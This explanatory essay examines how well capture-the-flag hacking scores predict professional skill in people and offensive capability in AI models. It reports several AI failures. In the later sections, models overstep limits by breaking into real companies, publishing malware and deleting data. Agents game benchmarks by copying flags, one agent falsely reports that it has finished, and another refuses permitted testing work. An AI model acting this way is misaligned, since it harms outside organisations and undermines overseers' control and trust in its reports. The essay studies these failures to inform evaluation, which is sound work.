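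A contest at New York University's CSAW instead requires AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams must submit their conversations with the AI or a full record of what their agents did. A correct flag earns no points if the record doesn't show how the team found it. In 2025, solved challenges made up 30% of the marks, creativity 50% and the presentation 20%. An employer could learn a good deal from such records, though the marks for creativity depend on judges' opinions.

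Organisers have also changed the puzzles. Organisers of one June 2026 contest promised challenges that resist AI agents, but admitted in their CTFtime (2026) listing that AI might still solve some. Debono thinks organisers cannot make puzzles harder as fast as AI improves. He prefers contests that rank teams by how well they do a task instead of whether they solve it. For one such challenge, he built a shooting game that teams had to reverse-engineer so they could write cheats and bots to beat each other. He says he does not know how to do the same for web or cryptography puzzles, and OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for people with ideas.

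Some of these changes make contests less open to people without credentials. Kolochenko noted years ago that talented young teams often could not afford to travel to on-site events. If employers trust only supervised finals, or if success online depends on paying for AI, a poor but gifted student may lose the chance to use contests to show employers their skill.

### Assisted scores and assisted work

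Testers increasingly use AI at work, so a contest that allows it might be a better work sample than one that bans it. Whether its scores predict job performance better depends on why players get different amounts of help from AI.

Suppose that scores in a contest without AI correlate 0.33 with job performance, the revised figure for work samples. Allowing AI then adds differences between players that are as large as the existing ones and unrelated to them. If the added differences come only from how much each player spends, the correlation falls:

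0.33 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.23

If they come from skill in directing AI, and that skill also correlates 0.33 with job performance, the correlation rises:

(0.33 + 0.33) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.47

An employer can remove the effect of money by giving all applicants the same AI system and the same budget. It also has to choose a task that the AI cannot finish alone, or everyone will get full marks.

The task should then require skills that people still contribute at work. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the winning strategy at one contest had become sending easy puzzles to fast models and hard ones to a stronger model. The company, which tests software for clients, adds that AI's success in CTFs carries over less well to professional assessments. Someone who excels at distributing puzzles among models may be no better than average at judging whether a reported flaw is real or matters to the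 client.

Checking the AI's work is probably the most important skill that these contests neglect. Some picoCTF players told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on other websites and submitted them without checking them. A penetration tester who worked this way would report flaws that don't exist to a client. Tang and colleagues' participants ran commands within 23 seconds of receiving them, which is harmless on a practice machine but could bring down a client's server. Deducting points for wrong answers and crashes would reward people who check first.

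A score earned with AI help also may not show what someone can do alone. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped programming students fix errors, but the advantage disappeared when the students lost access to the hints. This matters to a firm whose clients forbid testers from sending confidential code to an AI company.

For now, many employers are more worried about applicants who hide their use of AI. Rapid7, a security company, forbids applicants to use it in ways that misrepresent their skills. AI use is especially easy to hide in a challenge that applicants complete at home, so the interview afterwards matters more. One of Silent Signal's applicants asked an AI system to decode some data from the mushroom website and reported the contents, which the system had made up. A better system would have decoded the data correctly, and the firm might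 not have noticed the use of AI until the interview. Fluid Attacks avoids part of this problem by having applicants for testing jobs solve challenges during an interview with its head of hacking, according to its *Extensive hiring process*.

A firm could find out which kind of score is more useful by giving every applicant two similar challenges, one with AI and one without, and comparing both scores with the later job ratings of those it hires. It would need about 85 recruits, as in the President's Cup example, to detect a correlation of 0.3, and more to tell which of two correlations was higher. Hiring 85 people would take about 55 years at Silent Signal's rate, so several firms would have to pool their results.

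## What the human evidence implies for AI scores on the same tasks

Employers use hacking challenges to find out how applicants would do at work, and AI developers and governments use the same kind of puzzle to find out whether a language model could break into a real company. One common test is Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level CTFs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most employers would interview a person with that record, but their reasons may not apply to a model.

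### The argument from human transfer

People who solve many CTF puzzles tend to be good at offensive security work. A model solves as many puzzles as they do, so it would be good at that work too.

The first premise is uncertain, because nobody appears to have published a correlation between individual CTF scores and performance in any of the four jobs. Even if someone found a correlation of 0.5, the conclusion would be doubtful, because that figure would describe how the two vary together among people, a population that doesn't include the model.

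A person's contest score can indicate professional skill partly because ability, practice and persistence usually go together. Someone who solves hard puzzles has probably also spent years around computers and learned what a company's servers are for and why not to crash them. A model gets its skill from training on large amounts of text and practicing tasks that a program can mark, so skills that occur together in people need not occur together in a model.

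Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the general problem using a condition called measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the test result, ξ is the skill the test is meant to measure, g is the test-taker's group, and F gives the probabilities of the possible results. The equation requires that test-takers with equal skill have the same chance of each result, whatever their group. If a person and a model are equally good at attacking databases, but the model has read a published solution to the test puzzle, the model is more likely to solve it. The equation then no longer holds, and the same score indicates less skill in the model than in the person.

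Sühr and colleagues focus mainly on tests of intelligence and personality. They cite experiments from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), in which models took questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' scores did not predict how they ranked on related practical tasks. This is only weak evidence against CTF scores, because a hacking puzzle is much closer to hacking than a questionnaire about morality is to moral behaviour.

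AI tests in general also have a poor record on validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, to see whether they measure what their designers intend. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a disputed definition of what they were measuring or no definition, and nearly half came without any argument or evidence that they measured the right thing. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) says that benchmark designers care more about breadth, scale and difficulty than about validity. A difficult test can rank models for a year or two even if its scores don't predict anything about their work.

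There are already signs that a model can be good at one hacking skill without being as good at a related one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that models know a lot about CTF problems but cannot always use that knowledge to solve them. The testing company Irregular reports in the newer *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%. A human red teamer who had improved that much at breaking in would probably have become at least somewhat harder to catch.

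### Published solutions, shortcuts and repeated attempts

Most CTF organisers and players publish solutions after a contest, and models may be trained on them or find them online during a test. *CTFusion* (2026) compared AI agents, which are models that use tools to act on a computer, on an established set of old puzzles and in five live contests. Their average success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% in the live contests. Some of this gap may be because the live puzzles were harder. But one agent's score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1% when it could search the web, and in some cases it had copied the flag from a published solution.

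Human players can also copy flags. Contest organisers usually try to prevent this by writing new puzzles, but AI evaluators often reuse the same puzzles for years so that they can compare models.

Evaluators can check an agent's log for shortcuts. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They used two AI judges to find when each agent first exploited the target and when the flag first appeared. Among attempts that recovered the flag, only 62% to 87%, depending on the benchmark, showed a real exploit before the flag appeared.

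Not all of the remaining flags reflect cheating. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered nine. Working out a flag is a fair way to solve a cryptography puzzle, but the stricter count excludes it. In other cases, an agent came across a flag that the organisers had left easy to find. The researchers' method can't detect when an agent remembers the right approach from a published solution and carries it out properly, so nine is a poor estimate of how much published solutions helped.

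Requiring a visible exploit lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the ordinary and stricter scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. An evaluator who read the logs to check for exploits could therefore reach a different conclusion about which model was the most dangerous.

Models can also try again far more often than people. If an agent has a probability p of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

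1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can use all 30 attempts, because failures cost only money. In a red-team operation, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders. A score that requires only one success in many attempts is therefore more informative about vulnerability research than about red teaming.

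### When the puzzle is part of the job

These objections are much weaker when a score is a sample of the work itself rather than a sign of underlying ability. A model that finds a new flaw in a program and writes a working exploit has already done part of a vulnerability researcher's job, whether or not it used anything like human ability or persistence, and whether or not CTF scores predict performance among people.

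Some of the evidence comes from challenges too new for any model to have read the solutions. Tang and colleagues gave the 17 challenges from their university contest to 12 combinations of Claude models and agent software, and the more advanced agents outperformed most of the human teams. A good score in that contest is as much evidence of what those agents can exploit as it is of what a student can.

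A sample of work may even predict everyday performance more reliably for a model than for a person, because an agent doesn't put in less effort on routine work after the test. But an evaluator may give a model a larger budget than any customer would, in which case the test still overstates its everyday performance.

The sample also has to include the difficult parts of the job. In most CTF benchmarks, the agent faces a single target it knows to be vulnerable. *CTFExplorer* (2026) points out that such tests contain few distractions and dead ends, so they may overestimate how well agents reason. It instead has agents explore several targets and choose which ones to attack, addressing a weakness that CTFs for people also have.

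### Thirty of forty

In a hypothetical contest, a person and a model each solve 30 of 40 new puzzles. The person works alone for 48 hours without AI. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle, and a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The model might solve 20 of the puzzles every time and have a one-in-15 chance at each of the other 20. It would then be expected to solve about 30 with ten attempts at each puzzle, but about 21 with one. Evaluators would need both numbers to compare the two contestants. They should also read the logs to see how many flags have a visible exploit. If the share were the same as in the study by Milner and colleagues, 19 to 26 of the model's 30 flags would have one.

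| Question | The person's 30 flags | The model's 30 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting similar flaws in new programs | Good evidence | Good evidence if the logs show real exploits and the tools and budget stay the same |
| Working for a week without a flag | Some evidence | Almost none |
| Recognising that a system is secure | Weak evidence | Almost none |
| Staying within the permitted scope | Almost none | Almost none |
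| Explaining the flaw to a client | Weak evidence | Almost none |
| Working on many systems at once | One person can't | Many copies can, if someone pays for them |

The first row concerns the score as a sample of performance on similar tasks, and there the person and the model come out about equal. The next four rows depend on the score as a sign of performance in other work. An employer judging a person can at least refer to studies of work samples in other jobs. An evaluator can't apply those studies to a model, because nobody has measured the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance in a population that includes models.

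The model may still write excellent reports, and an evaluator could find out the same afternoon by asking it for one. An employer needs a contest result as a sign of skill more than an evaluator does, because observing an applicant at work for a month before hiring them is expensive.

No human contestant has the advantage in the last row. A model that performs as well as an average tester could examine 200 systems in the time a person takes to examine one. Comparing scores alone would understate how much it could find or how much damage it could do.

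### Professionals and AI agents on a university network

The best test of these predictions put AI agents and people to work on the same live target, a large university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 apiece and asked each for at least ten hours of work. They gave the same task to several AI systems, including their own agent software, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others. They scored each valid finding by its technical difficulty and severity.

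One version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, found nine valid flaws and placed second of 15, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The researchers did not test that version on CTF challenges. Three other systems had results on both Cybench and the live network.

| System | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network | Place of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 7th |
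| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 15th |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 14th |

The two systems that used GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent, did about equally well on the CTF tasks, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high on the live network. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to planning and the ability to work for a long time. ARTEMIS kept notes, divided the work into sessions and continued for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted the first ten. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and reported that it had finished. A person who solved nearly half of Cybench would be unlikely to leave a ten-hour job after two, so this is a clear case where a CTF score did not indicate persistence.

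MAPTA, another system using GPT-5, refused the task and found nothing. The score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, software and instructions. Employers don't have this problem with human applicants, whose skills stay much the same from job to job.

Technical skill carried over better than the ability to notice flaws. ARTEMIS had missed four flaws that people found. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail, it found each flaw at least once. CTF players start with a large hint, because they already know the machine has a flaw worth finding.

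The agents also made mistakes that few professionals would. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's reports were valid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login after the website had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows computer through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that people had given up on because their browsers couldn't load it.

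The study covered only one network and had too few participants for statistical tests. The university's staff knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the exercise did not measure stealth. The scoring rewarded difficult exploits more than a client might. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The results are less useful for comparing today's agents with professionals than for showing that equal CTF scores can hide large differences in performance at work.

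All the agents stayed within scope. The researchers had told them which parts of the network they could attack, and someone watched every session, ready to stop it.

### CTF tests that reached real systems

Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four tests that lacked that kind of supervision and isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes seven such runs. Each test was a CTF with a fictional story, a target machine and a flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

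The models' technical skill carried over to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data from a real company and deleted records. These intrusions succeeded, so CTF scores held up well here as a measure of exploitation skill. The models were also persistent, with runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work.

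The models' judgement about which targets were in scope did not carry over to real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, because the company was reachable and had a similar name to the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full copy. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

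Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the four cases, which the company then thought were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. When it reran parts of the logs with edited evidence, making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

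The evaluators are partly to blame, because none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, as a human tester would expect a contract to do. But stating the scope may not be enough. Anthropic later built a CTF task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These percentages are rough guides at best, because the models might act differently outside a simulation.

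People break rules too, as some of the Tularosa red teamers did, and CTF scores don't measure that tendency in people either. But employers have other safeguards, such as references, contracts and the applicant's fear of prosecution, and long experience of how people behave. None of these existed for the models, and Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how severe the problem was.

A search of about 481 million Anthropic transcripts, most of them from tests and training without internet access, found no other case as serious as these break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given it internet access on purpose. Such incidents can therefore happen even when the connection is not accidental.

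In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark, using at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect models to be capable of such an attack. In this case, test scores were a good guide to the models' abilities but a poor guide to whether they would carry out an attack.

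Evaluators can test respect for scope directly, but a perfect score on one such test evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement on another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In outside tests, however, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain free software, and created fake identities. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the results come from OpenAI's own documents.

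### AI entrants against human teams

Kearns and colleagues describe a Hack The Box contest in April 2025 in which five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges. The challenges were evidently so easy that only speed separated those five teams. The best AI team finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams.

Hack The Box held a larger comparison that November, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, which the company published in March 2026, compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI team solved. Across all teams, the AI teams' success rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams.

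That last figure depends heavily on how the company calculated it. It divided the AI success rate by the human one for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 2% and 0.5% solve a hard one, the ratios are 2 and 4. Their average is 3, although the AI teams' overall success rate is only about twice as high. For teams that completed at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports average success rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

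The ratio also fell to 1.69 when Hack The Box compared only the top 5% of AI teams with the top 5% of human teams. AI may help experts less, but the drop could also reflect the small sample, about six AI teams and 48 human teams, or the fact that strong teams already solve most challenges and have little room to improve. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more serious from the start. Hack The Box sells training for both people and AI agents, and its advice to employers goes well beyond what a contest can support.

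In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for businesses, AI agents competed on the same teams as people. The company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 93 agent accounts on 54 teams earned 4.6% of all points. That is a lower limit on AI's contribution, because people could also use an AI assistant and submit the flag from their own account.

The AI entrant at Codegate, a South Korean contest held in July 2026, shows how much a ranking depends on the opponents. KAIST, a Korean university, built the system with the contest's organisers. Kim (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it placed 18th in the open division, for which 20 teams had qualified, and second in the junior division, for which 20 players under 19 had. An earlier report by Kim placed it seventh in the open division at one point on the first day.

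The system can look weak or nearly unbeatable, depending on whether someone hears only about its 18th place or only about its second place. The human finalists came from a field of 3,333 people, so even the last of them was probably a very good player. The AI entrant was invited and did not have to qualify, so we can't tell where it would have finished in the whole field.

*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (Yoo 2026, Newsway) relays the view that AI still could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems, but it also attributes the winners' success to combining several AI models. If so, the contest compared an AI system working alone with people using their own AI systems, and we can infer little from the result about how people without AI would have done.

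### What evaluators use instead of CTFs

The best models now solve nearly everything in the older tests. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates on OpenAI's CTF tests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Five months later, Anthropic considered Cybench too easy to be informative about its best models. Evaluators can't rank models that all get full marks, just as employers couldn't rank the top 50 picoCTF teams in 2026. Epoch AI found that several nearly solved benchmarks had hidden a large difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

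Even a perfect score applies only to the conditions of the test. In the study by Milner and colleagues, agents had a budget of $3 per attempt, and the six models recovered the flag in a median of only 36% of Cybench attempts. One of the six was Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of a model that had solved everything in Anthropic's own tests.

AISI has had the same difficulty with its set of short hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

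AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a series of steps. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models got further with a larger computing budget, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. In May, Mythos Preview completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

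The ranges test movement through a network better than any jeopardy puzzle does. But the agent starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so the ranges, like human CTFs, don't test stealth. AISI plans to add active defences, which would test it.

Other new tests use real software. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on tests including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and one based on Firefox 147. Irregular built a benchmark around real systems because an attacker who finds a flaw can't always use it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the faulty code may not be running, or the attacker may be unable to reach it. Searching for flaws in live products would be even more realistic, but the results would depend partly on luck, and nobody could repeat the test once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. GPT-6 Astra consistently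 found and exploited serious flaws in Irregular's tests but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

This resembles people's move from CTFs to exploit contests. OpenAI also defines its highest level of hacking risk by results instead of contest scores. A model reaches that level if it can develop exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

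David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, criticized the new tests in Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), saying that evaluators are still measuring the bare fundamentals. He wants tests to include how much an attack costs and how quickly an agent gets past security controls. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone, including CTFs, don't measure how much AI helps defenders. A model that solves every puzzle might make companies safer if they use it to fix their systems before attackers exploit them.

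Nobody yet knows how well any of these tests predict what a model would do on a defended network, but evaluators could find out more easily than employers can. They can avoid range restriction by giving every model both a CTF and a realistic exercise, including those that do poorly on the CTF. They can also repeat the exercise with the same model as often as their budget allows.

Researchers testing whether CTF scores predict performance on a realistic network would have to choose the models carefully. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so the two would correlate strongly in any group that mixed models from 2024 and 2026, and release date might predict performance just as well. For a fairer comparison, researchers could use models released within a few months of each other and check whether those with higher CTF scores also got further on the network. There are few such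 models, and many come from the same developers, so the result would be less certain than one from an equal number of unrelated people.
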